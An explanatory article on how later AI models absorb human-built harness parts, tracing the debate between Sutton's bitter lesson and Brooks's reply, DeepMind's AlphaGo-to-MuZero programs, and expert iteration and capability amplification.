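# Absorption of human-built harness components into later AI models

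## What a harness is and what counts as absorbing a part of it

An AI system usually consists of a trained model and the surrounding software, instructions and human preparation that let it carry out a task. Developers often first reach a result with a great deal of this surrounding design and later repeat it with much less. One way this can happen is absorption, in which a newer model does by itself a job that people had earlier built a separate part to do.

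Google DeepMind's 2024 and 2025 attempts at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly six-problem competition for pre-university students, show the change. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), people had to translate that year's problems by hand into formal languages, in which a computer can check every step of a proof, before AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 could start. The systems then solved four problems, taking up to three days, for a silver-medal score. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, describe a version of the Gemini language model that took the next year's problems as printed, without human translation, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It solved five within the 4.5-hour limit, enough for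 gold. But the developers still prepared Gemini for the task by giving it a curated corpus of solved problems and putting hints about IMO problems into its instructions. It is also unclear from this result whether the model had learned to do the translation itself or worked in a way that made translation unnecessary.

### Model, harness and part

The model is the trained network with its learned weights. A language model takes in text and produces text. It can write a request to use a tool, but Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that other software must carry out the request, and that the model has no memory between calls and no loop. The harness, or scaffold, is everything people build around the model to make it perform: prompts, tools, search, memory, control flow, and checkers.

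The word "harness" has no settled meaning. Hugging Face separates scaffolding (the instructions, tool descriptions and formats the model works from) from the harness (the code that calls the model, handles its tool requests and ends the run). It also notes that "harness" is used for everything except the model in products such as Claude Code. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "scaffolding" and "harness" as synonyms and keeps "evaluation harness" for the separate system that sets tasks and grades the results. The broad sense suits the question of absorption, because a better model can make a sentence in a prompt unnecessary as well as a piece of code.

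*mini-swe-agent*, a small coding agent from the Princeton and Stanford team behind the programming benchmark SWE-bench, has an agent class of about 100 lines of Python. A prompt describes a reported bug. A loop sends the text to the model, runs the command in the reply in a shell (a text interface for operating a computer), appends the output to the history and calls the model again. A developer could add the project's tests to this loop, so that every failure goes back to the model before it finishes. The tests would then be part of the agent. If graders run the same tests only after the agent has stopped, the tests measure the agent without helping it, so they belong to the evaluation harness.

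A hand-built part is a piece of human design that a developer can remove while the rest still runs. In the coding agent, it might be a rule that tests run after each edit, or an instruction in the prompt to reproduce the bug before changing anything. It can also be outside the harness, such as a set of worked examples of bug repairs that programmers wrote for training.

A scaffolded milestone is a result that developers first reached with substantial parts made for that task, and a native result is a comparable one reached without them. A native result may still use a minimal harness. SWE-bench's "Bash Only" leaderboard, which is meant to compare models on equal terms, gives every model a shell and a simple loop but no special tools. The *mini-swe-agent* team reports that Gemini 3 Pro reached 74% on the SWE-bench Verified problem set with this equipment. Results must be comparable in their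 conditions as well as their scores, so a model has not repeated an old result if it matches the score only with a hundred times the computation or on easier problems.

### Five things that can happen to a part

An engineer at Anthropic who built a harness for long programming jobs observed that every component "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own", and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. To test them, the engineer first cut the harness back drastically, but could not match the original performance or tell which pieces had mattered. Removing one component at a time worked better.

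That experiment needs two models to detect absorption. Suppose the part is the rule that runs the tests after each edit, and the score is the number of bugs fixed out of 100. The figures below are invented.

| | Old model with part | Old model without | New model with part | New model without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part was useless | 45 | 45 | 60 | 60 |
| New model absorbed it | 45 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
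| New model is better, part still helps | 45 | 30 | 75 | 60 |

Because developers change the model and the harness together, public comparisons often contain only the first and last columns, which are the same in all three rows.

Some parts of a harness are dropped because they never had any effect. A developer can check for this by removing the part from the *old* model's harness and seeing whether the score falls. Agents' results vary from run to run, so a difference of a few bugs in a hundred can be chance, and the comparison needs repeated trials. Two parts can also do the same job. If the prompt tells the model to run the tests and the loop also runs them, removing either part alone changes nothing, and a developer who removes them one at a time will wrongly conclude that both are useless.

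Absorption requires that the part helped the old model, that the new model without it does at least as well as the old model with it, and that putting it back does not improve the new model further. The last condition rules out the case in the bottom row of the table, where the new model is better overall but still does the part's job badly. The test also requires describing the job by its function. The 2025 model took over the olympiad translators' job if that job was to get the content of a printed problem into the solver, but not if it was to write statements in a formal language, which the model did not use.

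A general-purpose tool, rather than the model, can take over some or all of a discarded component's work. In 2024, the *mini-swe-agent* team put much of its effort into special tools and interfaces for an earlier program, SWE-agent. A year later, it found that much of this was unnecessary and gave the model a plain shell. Withholding the tool from the new model shows which work the tool took over. Without a shell, this agent cannot open a file, so the shell has taken over showing and editing files. The model has absorbed another part of the old interface's work, choosing which commands to run.

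Relocation is harder to see because the part leaves the visible harness but survives elsewhere, in training data, the developer's own service or a shared toolkit. For example, Anthropic's programming harness for Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to clear the conversation periodically and start a fresh agent from a written handover, partly because the model tended to wrap up early as it approached what it took to be the limit of its context window (the text it can take in at once). Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked this tendency, and the engineer dropped the resets. The conversation still outgrew the window, but Anthropic's standard agent toolkit now summarised earlier text automatically to deal with this. The model had therefore absorbed one job of the resets, while the job of keeping the text short had moved into the toolkit.

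The test for relocation is to look along the whole chain of production for human work that still does the same job, and then to try a case that work does not cover. The test is necessary because human work can move from the harness into the training data. For example, developers might delete the instruction to reproduce a bug before editing, and train the next model on thousands of demonstrations in which a programmer reproduces the bug first. If the model then does the same in programming languages that nobody demonstrated, its weights now do the job. If every new kind of bug requires a new batch of demonstrations, people are still doing the work at an earlier stage.

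Lastly, a model can write the part in place of a person. A fine-tuned Gemini translated about a million ordinary-language problems into the formal statements AlphaProof needed for training. *Gold-Medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi and colleagues) reports progress towards automating the same kind of translation for geometry problems. Models can also write harness code. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, describes Meta-Harness, a system that searches over harness configurations and has produced some that beat hand-designed ones on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. This outcome can be recognised by checking that a model wrote the part and that deleting it lowers the score, which shows that the system still relies on it.

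Only absorption in this strict sense shows that a trained model has gained an ability that people previously had to supply from outside. A useless part supplied no ability for the model to absorb. A shell, a relocated summariser and a machine-written harness all still run outside the weights, even when they save people a lot of work. Some parts can never be absorbed, because weights alone cannot execute a command or provide access to a file system. Guo and colleagues similarly write that internalisation "shifts the division of labor rather than removing the harness". In their account, short stretches of behaviour may move into the model, while the harness still provides access, stored state and safety controls.

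### Sutton's bitter lesson and Brooks's reply

The dispute over whether hand-built parts last is older than language-model agents. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) looked back over seven decades of AI research and concluded that general methods able to exploit more computation end up far ahead of the alternatives.

Sutton argues that researchers tend to work as if the amount of computation available to them were fixed, although its price per unit has fallen exponentially for decades. If the amount were fixed, building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that cannot. Sutton grants that knowledge and computation need not conflict, but he thinks they do in practice, because time spent on one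 is not spent on the other, researchers become attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a method in ways that make it harder to scale. In the pattern he describes, built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, but its gains later level off and it even holds back progress, and the breakthrough comes from scaling up search and learning.

He gives four historical examples. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern about twenty years later, when programs combined large-scale search with a way of judging positions learned through self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, entrants who encoded their knowledge of words, phonemes and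 the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did more computation. Deep learning later went further in the same direction. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed features such as edges with neural networks that keep only convolution (applying the same small filter at every position in an image) and certain kinds of invariance.

Sutton's thesis has two limits when applied to harnesses. First, he counts search among the general methods that win, and search often runs outside the network. His thesis therefore implies that systems will stop using built-in knowledge of chess openings or phonemes, but it gives no reason to expect a network to absorb a general search procedure. Second, his evidence is a set of famous cases whose outcomes were already known, and he doesn't count how much built-in knowledge survived.

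The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, where he took up the vision example. Convolution is itself human design. People built it in so that a network would recognise an object anywhere in the frame, and training a network to learn this from scratch would take many orders of magnitude more computation. Networks also make mistakes because they lack other knowledge that people have. Brooks cites a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person makes this mistake, because people know that stop signs are red and perceive the colour as constant in changing light. Enough labelled images could teach a network the same thing, but people would then be putting the knowledge into the images and labels, and Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to present that as success without human design. He says the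 same of choosing an architecture and a training regime for each problem.

Brooks also disputes the premise about cost. He cites reports that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was stretching from one year to twenty, and notes that a self-driving car needs 2,500 watts for computing, while a human brain needs 20. He concludes that we should count the total cost of a solution, including all the human ingenuity it requires.

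The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since Sutton never claimed that learning systems need no designers. Sutton and Brooks disagree about whether the human work that remains is as specific to the task as the work that disappeared. Some of Brooks's examples are stronger than others on this point. Labels for road signs help only with road signs, so moving knowledge into them saves little work. A convolutional layer, which people had to invent only once, is useful for almost any image task.

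Two kinds of evidence could separate Sutton's view from Brooks's. The first is an inventory of human input per task, including data, labels and architecture, across successive versions of a system. If Sutton is right, the total should shrink as computation grows, and one recipe should carry over to new tasks with little redesign. If Brooks is right, the total should stay roughly level while the input moves to different parts of the system. The second is a comparison of versions trained with and without a given part at several scales of computation. The version without it should eventually overtake the other if Sutton is right, but on Brooks's view the gap should persist or take too many resources to close. The 2025 olympiad result cannot decide the matter because Luong and Lockhart give no score for Gemini without the curated solutions and the hints. DeepMind's game-playing programs from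 AlphaGo to MuZero come closer to a usable test because their designers removed human games, hand-made features and finally the rules in successive versions.

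## Human games, features and rules from AlphaGo to MuZero

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. Between 2015 and 2019 DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, built four generations of programs that play it: AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero. Each later generation dropped some part of the human design used in the one before, and DeepMind reported that each matched or beat a version of its predecessor. DeepMind also published experiments that isolate the effect of some of these parts.

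Chess programmers had long written down much of what a strong player looks for. For Go, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, no scientist found heuristics that worked well, so the knowledge had to come from data. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe how the first AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a search. The policy network gave each possible move a probability. DeepMind trained it to predict human experts' moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server, and then improved it through games against itself. The value network estimated who would win from a given position.

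AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one at a time and spends more effort on those that look promising. The policy network narrowed the choice of moves. To judge a position, the search combined the value network's estimate with the results of rollouts, in which a simpler, faster policy played the game to the end. The networks also received board features that people had chosen. This version beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a similar program with larger networks beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

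| Part | AlphaGo (2015–16) | AlphaGo Zero (2017) | AlphaZero (2017–18) | MuZero (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human game records | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hand-chosen board features | Yes | No: recent stone positions and the colour to play | Not in Go; castling rights, repetitions and similar counts in chess and shogi | Board encoding similar to AlphaZero's; screen images in Atari |
| Fast rollouts | Yes | No | No | No |
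| Separate policy and value networks | Yes | No: one network with two outputs | No | No, but added networks to encode positions and predict the effects of moves |
| Board symmetries | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Known rules inside the search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for the legal moves in the current position |
| Tree search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward signal from outside | Win or loss | Win or loss | Win, draw or loss | Win, draw or loss; points in Atari |

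### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search

AlphaGo Zero began with random weights and saw no human games. Its single network takes in a position *s* and produces two outputs. One is **p**, a list of probabilities for the 361 points on the board and for passing. The other is *v*, a number between −1 and 1 that estimates whether the player to move will lose or win. Training repeats a cycle of six steps:

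1. The program runs 1,600 simulations from the current position, which takes about 0.4 seconds. At each position *s* along the way, a simulation follows the move *a* with the highest value of Q(s, a) + U(s, a). Here Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move, and U = c · P(s, a) · √(total visits to all moves from s) / (1 + N(s, a)). P is the probability the network gave the move beforehand, N is the number of visits to the move so far, and c is a constant that controls how widely the search explores.
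2. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it once. The probabilities become the P values for the moves from there, and the estimate *v* updates the averages and visit counts along the path back to the start.
3. The program turns the visit counts for the current position into probabilities **π**, with each move's share proportional to N raised to the power 1/τ. For the first 30 moves of a game τ is 1, so a move with twice the visits is twice as likely. After that τ is close to zero, and the program plays the most-visited move. Random noise added to the starting probabilities lets the search try moves it would otherwise ignore.
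4. At the end of the game the rules determine the winner. The program stores every position with its **π** and a number *z*, which is +1 if the player to move in that position went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
5. An optimiser adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + λ‖θ‖². The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities equal those from the search. The third, with λ = 0.0001, discourages large weights so that the network does not overfit.
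6. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and generates the next 25,000 games of self-play.

An invented position with three legal moves shows why the visit counts are useful to learn from. The search has run 100 simulations, and c is 1.

| Move | Network's P | Visits N | Average value Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 30 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
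| B | 0.30 | 60 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.10 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

The network initially gave A the highest probability, so the early simulations went there. But the positions after B scored better, and most of the later simulations followed B because of its higher average. The next simulation would also follow B, because B has the highest total. With τ at 1, the visit counts give **π** = (0.30, 0.60, 0.10), which reverses the network's ranking of A and B.

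Suppose the network's estimate for this position was v = 0.1 and the player to move eventually won, so z = 1. The value term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The policy term is −(0.30 ln 0.60 + 0.60 ln 0.30 + 0.10 ln 0.10), or about 1.11, and the loss before regularisation is 1.92. If training moves the network's outputs to **p** = (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) and v = 0.2, the loss falls to about 1.63. The next time a similar position comes up, the search starts with a higher prior probability for B and can use its simulations to look further ahead.

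The loop works because the search, as Silver and colleagues note, usually selects much stronger moves than the network does alone. Training the network to reproduce the search's choices, a form of distillation, therefore improves the network, and the better network then makes the search stronger. AlphaGo's policy network had initially learned which moves are worth considering from human game records. AlphaGo Zero got that information from search and the results of its own games, so people did not have to supply it at an earlier stage instead.

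### Removing the human games, features and rollouts

AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had trained for months and beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0 under the time limits of the Lee Sedol match. It ran on one machine with four of Google's TPU chips, while its opponent used 48. A second run used a network twice as deep, lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games.

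AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and a different training method, so these matches do not show how much the human material mattered. A closer comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which used the same kind of network, reinforcement learning and search algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but kept AlphaGo's hand-chosen features and rollouts and started its training from human games. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games. The version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days beat Master 89–11.

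This is good evidence that a strong enough training method no longer needed the human material. But the result covers three parts at once, so it does not show whether each one alone was harmless, harmful or useful. For example, rollouts might have taken up thinking time, while the human games made no difference in the end.

In a separate experiment on the human games, Silver and colleagues trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture to predict the moves of players on the online server, and compared it with the network that learned from self-play. The human-trained network was stronger at first. It also remained better at predicting professionals' moves, with 54.3% correct against 49.0% for the self-play network after three days. Yet the self-play program beat the human-trained one within 24 hours of training. Human games therefore helped early on, but the experiment did not test a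 network that starts from human games and then continues with self-play. Master did that, but it also had the features and rollouts.

The evidence on the hand-chosen features is weaker. The AlphaGo team had found that its original policy network predicted expert moves with 57.0% accuracy using all the features, and 55.7% using only the raw board and the move history. The loss is small, but accuracy at predicting human moves is a poor measure of playing strength, as the human-trained network shows.

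Some of AlphaGo Zero's advantage came from new human design. To measure how much the network design contributed, DeepMind trained four networks on the same two million self-play games and combined each with AlphaGo Zero's search. Replacing AlphaGo's convolutional network with a residual one, in which shortcuts carry information past groups of layers, added over 600 Elo points. A 200-point Elo lead means winning about 75% of games. Merging the policy and value networks added about another 600 points. The merged network was slightly worse at predicting moves but better at judging positions. Silver and colleagues attribute the gain partly to saved computation, but mainly to training on both tasks, which pushes the network towards a representation useful for both.

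The table's row on separate networks therefore shows a human redesign rather than a model learning to do without a part. The new arrangement was more effective and happened to be simpler. This fits Brooks's point that choosing an architecture is human work too, although residual networks were originally developed for image recognition rather than for Go.

### How much of the play still came from search

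DeepMind also had AlphaGo Zero's network play in a tournament without using search. In each position, the network played the move it gave the highest probability. The other programs had five seconds per move.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day version, with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
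| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Removing the search from AlphaGo Zero lowered its rating by 2,130 points, more than the 1,446-point gap between the full AlphaGo Zero and the program that beat Lee Sedol. Even after learning to imitate the search over millions of games, the network alone was much weaker than the two together.

Even without search, a single pass through AlphaGo Zero's network came close to the strength of the oldest program, the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. That version used rollouts, hand-chosen features, two networks and a search spread over 176 graphics processors. The network alone was rated only 89 Elo points lower, which corresponds to winning roughly 37% of games against it.

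Search still fails the strict test of absorption, because the newer model without search does not quite match the older one with it, and restoring search makes the newer model far stronger. A network can learn much of what a search of a given quality finds, but a search that uses this network will find more. The experiment is also limited because DeepMind trained this network to guide a search, and a network designed to play alone might do better. Researchers have since trained chess networks to play without search.

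Search was also essential during training because it produced the move probabilities that the network learned from. A developer who shipped the network without search would still have needed search to train it.

### AlphaZero and the parts specific to one game

AlphaGo Zero still contained knowledge specific to Go. A Go position keeps its meaning when the board is rotated or reflected, so AlphaGo Zero turned each self-play position into eight training examples. During search, it also evaluated positions in a randomly chosen orientation. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move in only one direction and castling differs between the two sides.

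*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which played Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero dropped the symmetries for all three games, as well as the match that each new network had to win before it could generate games. It also kept almost all settings the same across games. The later journal version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), reports that AlphaZero won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero.

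The opponent in that match was the three-day AlphaGo Zero, not the stronger 40-day version. Both programs had trained for 700,000 steps, but AlphaZero processed twice as many positions at each step and trained on Go for 13 days. In a shorter run reported in the earlier preprint, AlphaZero beat the same opponent in 60 of 100 games. It had trained on 21 million self-play games, with half as many simulations per move as AlphaGo Zero, which had trained on 4.9 million. Silver and colleagues conclude that a general method recovered what the symmetries had provided, but it did so with more training data, which is the exchange of built-in knowledge for computation that Sutton predicts in his essay.

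In chess, AlphaZero replaced far more human design. Its main opponent, Stockfish, was a conventional champion program that scored positions with a weighted sum of human-written features, such as material, pawn structure and king safety. It resolved captures and checks with a special search before applying this score, and used many chess-specific rules to decide which moves to examine first and which to skip. Such programs also used an opening book and a table of perfect moves for endgames with few pieces. AlphaZero had none of these, and in 1,000 games against Stockfish it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. In shogi, it won 91.2% of its games against the champion program Elmo.

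AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish. Its network had taken over much of the choice of which lines to search. The two programs ran on different hardware, since Stockfish could not use the TPUs AlphaZero was designed for, so position counts don't measure how much computation each used. AlphaZero's self-play for chess took only about nine hours, but it ran on 5,000 TPUs.

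The matches show that a system can play better without the conventional parts, but not that those parts had become useless. In the preprint, Silver and colleagues say some of them could likely improve AlphaZero further, and leave this for later research. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper on the Go program KataGo, found that adding some game-specific input features still significantly improved learning. The third condition for absorption, that restoring the part brings no benefit, was therefore untested for chess and doubtful for Go.

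AlphaZero also needed some human preparation for each game. Silver and colleagues list five kinds of knowledge that it kept:

- The inputs and outputs had a grid structure that matched the board.
- The search had a perfect simulator of the rules, which it used to work out the position after each move and to recognise and score the end of a game.
- The encoding of positions and moves reflected the rules. For chess there were 119 layers of input, including castling rights and the number of moves without progress, against 17 layers for Go.
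- The amount of random exploration depended on how many legal moves a game typically has.
- Games that went on too long ended at a limit based on typical game length.

Some details of this preparation made little difference. People had designed a stack of 73 layers to represent chess moves, with separate layers for queen-like moves, knight moves and promotions. When the team replaced this with a plain list of possible moves, training was slightly slower and the final strength was almost the same. But the search could not take a step without the simulator.

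### MuZero's learned model of the game

MuZero removed the simulator from the search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) identifies three purposes for which the earlier programs used the rules while looking ahead: to find the position that follows a move, to exclude illegal moves, and to recognise the end of the game. MuZero learned substitutes for all three.

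MuZero has three learned functions. The representation function *h* turns the observed board and its recent history into a hidden state, a block of numbers with no prescribed meaning. The dynamics function *g* takes a hidden state and a possible move, and returns a new hidden state and a predicted reward. The prediction function *f* gives move probabilities and a value for any hidden state, much as AlphaZero's network did for a board. To look three moves ahead, the search applies *h* once and *g* three times, without constructing the boards those moves would produce.

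The dynamics function, *g*, learns the effects of moves through training, without being given the rules. Suppose MuZero has played a game of chess against itself, and training selects the position after move 20. The network encodes this position, then receives the next five moves from the recorded game, one at a time. After each move, it is trained to predict the move probabilities that the search produced at that point and the eventual result of the game. It is also trained to predict any reward that followed the move, except in board games, where only the result counts. An error at the fifth step leads to corrections in all three of the network's functions, including *g*, which produced the intermediate states.

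Nothing in this training requires the hidden state to resemble a chessboard. If capturing a rook changes who is likely to win and which moves are good, the dynamics function has to represent those effects somehow, but it can ignore any detail that doesn't affect the predictions. Because the training games contain no illegal moves, the network quickly learns to give such moves a very low probability. The search can also continue past a checkmate, and the network learns in training to keep predicting the same result afterward.

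MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, while using a smaller network to evaluate each position. Schrittwieser and colleagues then compared the two programs in Go with different thinking times. Both had trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, but MuZero's learned model kept up with AlphaZero's perfect simulator in searches of up to 10 seconds. The longer searches should have exposed any serious accumulation of small errors in the learned dynamics.

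This makes the simulator the clearest case of absorption in the series. AlphaZero's search depended on it, but MuZero's search performed as well without it, so there is little reason to expect a gain from restoring it in Go. The test is imperfect because no version of MuZero ran with the true rules. People also designed MuZero's dynamics function, but did not write a different one for each board game.

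The rules remained in the environment, the software in which MuZero played its games. This software supplied the legal moves in the current position, the new position after each move played, and the result at the end. MuZero looked ahead without using the rules, but it could not have trained without a working implementation of the game. For each board game, 1,000 TPUs generated games of self-play and 16 trained the network.

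People also continued to prepare the inputs. In chess, MuZero received the last 100 board positions, up from eight in AlphaZero, so that it could predict draws correctly. The designers encoded each chess move for the dynamics function as eight layers of numbers marking the starting square, the destination, whether that destination was on the board, and the type of promotion. They used 11 layers for each shogi move.

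MuZero also played 57 Atari video games, with recent screen images and actions as input. It set new records for the average and median score, and beat the previous best system in 42 of them. The points supplied by the environment were its only guide to good play. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are rare, MuZero scored 0, while human testers averaged 4,753.

The value of search also depends on the game. In Atari, MuZero played well even when it chose moves from its policy alone, and its scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had internalised the benefits of search by the end of training. In Go, longer searches added much more strength than in Atari throughout training. Evidence that a model has absorbed search in one kind of game is therefore only weak evidence that it would do so in another.

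### Marcus's objection

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed the idea that AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero had learned from nothing, in a paper that came out before MuZero. DeepMind had put the words "without human knowledge" in the title of the AlphaGo Zero paper and described the program as starting *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, treats a system's abilities as the product of four things: built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing information, built-in knowledge, and experience. He argues that none of the three programs came close to a true blank slate, which would have minimal built-in algorithms and no built-in representations or knowledge.

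Marcus's main example is tree search, which programmers wrote and the network did not learn. He also points to convolution, as Brooks later did, and to the symmetries, rules and board structure of Go. Most of the seventeen people who wrote the AlphaGo Zero paper knew Go well, including Fan Hui. Marcus compares the AlphaGo programs with DeepMind's 2015 Atari system, which had no built-in game rules or tree search and did not expand its training data in game-specific ways, as AlphaGo Zero did by rotating boards. He assumes that the Atari system could not have mastered Go unaltered, and infers that AlphaGo owed part of its success to the extra structure.

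The table supports Marcus most clearly on tree search. All four systems use it, and the tournament result without it shows how much AlphaGo Zero depended on it. All four also use convolution. Marcus said he would be astonished if DeepMind could match its results in comparable training time without convolution or something with a similar function. None of the four systems tests this, because even the experiment with different architectures compared only convolutional networks.

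Marcus is less successful on the symmetries. He noticed that AlphaZero did not use them in chess, and presumed that people had chosen which additions to include for each game. But AlphaZero left them out in Go too, and still beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. He was right that the programs he examined could not learn rules or game representations and relied on programmers to embed them. Nearly two years later, MuZero could learn at least the rules it used in planning, though people still designed the encoding of boards and moves.

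Marcus also predicted that a system that could play both board games and, without prior knowledge, video games would likely need "a broader set of innate machinery" than either kind of system had used alone. MuZero played both. It had less built-in knowledge than AlphaZero, because its search no longer contained the rules, but it had more built-in machinery: a dynamics function, a way of handling rewards during a game, and a method for scaling values when the range of scores is unknown. Atari also needed its own image-processing layers and some different training settings. Marcus's prediction was correct if "machinery" means general algorithms, but not if it means knowledge about particular games, which decreased.

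In an experiment on the Atari game *Ms. Pacman*, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training method with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action directly and which they ran without search. The network learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Search was therefore useful in training, even though it added little during play in this game. This supports Marcus's general argument for built-in structure, but it contradicts his view, in his comparison with the older Atari system, that tree search was of little value in Atari because short-term tactics were enough.

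How much Marcus's objection weakens DeepMind's claim depends on what counts as human knowledge. The AlphaGo Zero paper's title is too broad, but its abstract claims only that the program used no domain knowledge "beyond game rules". In their methods, Silver and colleagues list the rules, the scoring system, the grid and the symmetries. They count what someone would have to replace before the program could learn a different game of the same kind, which excludes tree search and convolution. Marcus counts everything that people built in, whether or not it carries over to another game.

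AlphaZero and MuZero give some support to DeepMind's way of counting. The same search method and much the same network worked in chess and shogi, and with modifications in Atari, so these parts were not disguised knowledge of Go. The four systems also bear on the dispute between Sutton and Brooks, because the parts tied to one game became fewer while the remaining human design became useful for more games. The total amount of human design did not shrink at every step, since MuZero added machinery when it removed the simulator.

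Marcus last questions how far such results extend. He calls DeepMind's approach a reductive strategy, in which researchers build a system that performs well, then repeatedly remove built-in parts while keeping its performance. He sees merit in this but doubts that having fewer built-in parts is always better, since learning something from scratch can be slow or dangerous. He also warns that a small set of built-in parts that is enough for one class of tasks may fail on another. Go, chess and shogi have two players, no hidden information, no chance and a clear winner. MuZero added single-player video games with intermediate rewards. Schrittwieser and colleagues say that their method does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker, and leave dynamics that involve chance to future work.

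All four systems also trained on games that a computer could play millions of times and score automatically. They needed no human examples because this gave them almost unlimited practice and feedback. Where attempts are expensive, or only a person can judge the result, self-play could not replace the information in human examples in the same way.

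## How an outer procedure is trained into a network, and where that fails

AlphaGo Zero's cycle of search and imitation is one case of a general method for training a network to do a harness's work. Developers run a model inside a procedure, such as a search or a round of checks, that produces better outputs than the model does alone. They keep the better outputs, train the model to produce them directly, and put the improved model back inside the procedure. Each cycle can improve the model only as much as the procedure improves its outputs, and the network may be unable to learn all of that improvement.

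### Expert iteration and capability amplification

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) developed the recipe independently of AlphaGo Zero and called it expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. They called the network the apprentice and the search the expert. As in AlphaGo Zero, each new apprentice learns to predict the expert's preferences in positions from self-play, then guides the search to make a stronger expert. They tested the method on 9 × 9 Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board with a chain of stones.

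Anthony and colleagues first tried the imitation step alone. The expert was a plain search with 10,000 simulations per move and random rollouts. One network learned to predict only the search's chosen move. Another learned to match the share of simulations that went to each move, as AlphaGo Zero's network did. Both mispredicted the search's choice about 47% of the time, but the network trained on shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. Training on shares penalised the network only a little for confusing two moves that the search rated almost equally, and more for missing a clearly better one.

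After training on three more batches of 100,000 positions, this network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated. A single pass through the network was now as good as 10,000 simulations. Search was still useful, however. A search that used the network beat the plain search in 97% of games, while a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. After further cycles, apprentices playing without search became stronger than the earliest experts.

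The final program, using search, also beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion that used a hand-made theorem prover to discard inferior moves. It won 75.3% of games when both ran 10,000 simulations, and 59.3% when MoHex ran ten times as many. A newer MoHex, about 250 Elo points stronger on a larger board, was not available for the comparison. Anthony and colleagues designed their program's inputs to mark which stones were connected to each edge, and such connections decide the game, although they describe the program as having no knowledge of Hex beyond the rules.

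The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AlphaGo Zero's training method could work outside games. His *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) starts with a weak policy A, a model that decides what to do in a given situation. Amplification means calling A many times to produce better decisions than a single call would. Training then teaches A to make those better decisions directly. In AlphaGo Zero, A is the network and amplification is the tree search. Elsewhere, A might answer questions, and amplification might split a hard question into parts, answer each with A and combine the results. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) developed this idea for tasks too complicated for people to judge directly.

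Christiano hoped that this would help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, because developers would not have to write down a complete goal for the system to maximise. But a commenter on his post pointed out that a simulated game of Go always ends with a winner, even if both players are bad, so the result corrects the search from outside the network. Splitting questions into parts has no explicit goal to provide such a correction. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable. Without a reliable way to identify better outputs, repeated imitation can train the procedure's mistakes into the network.

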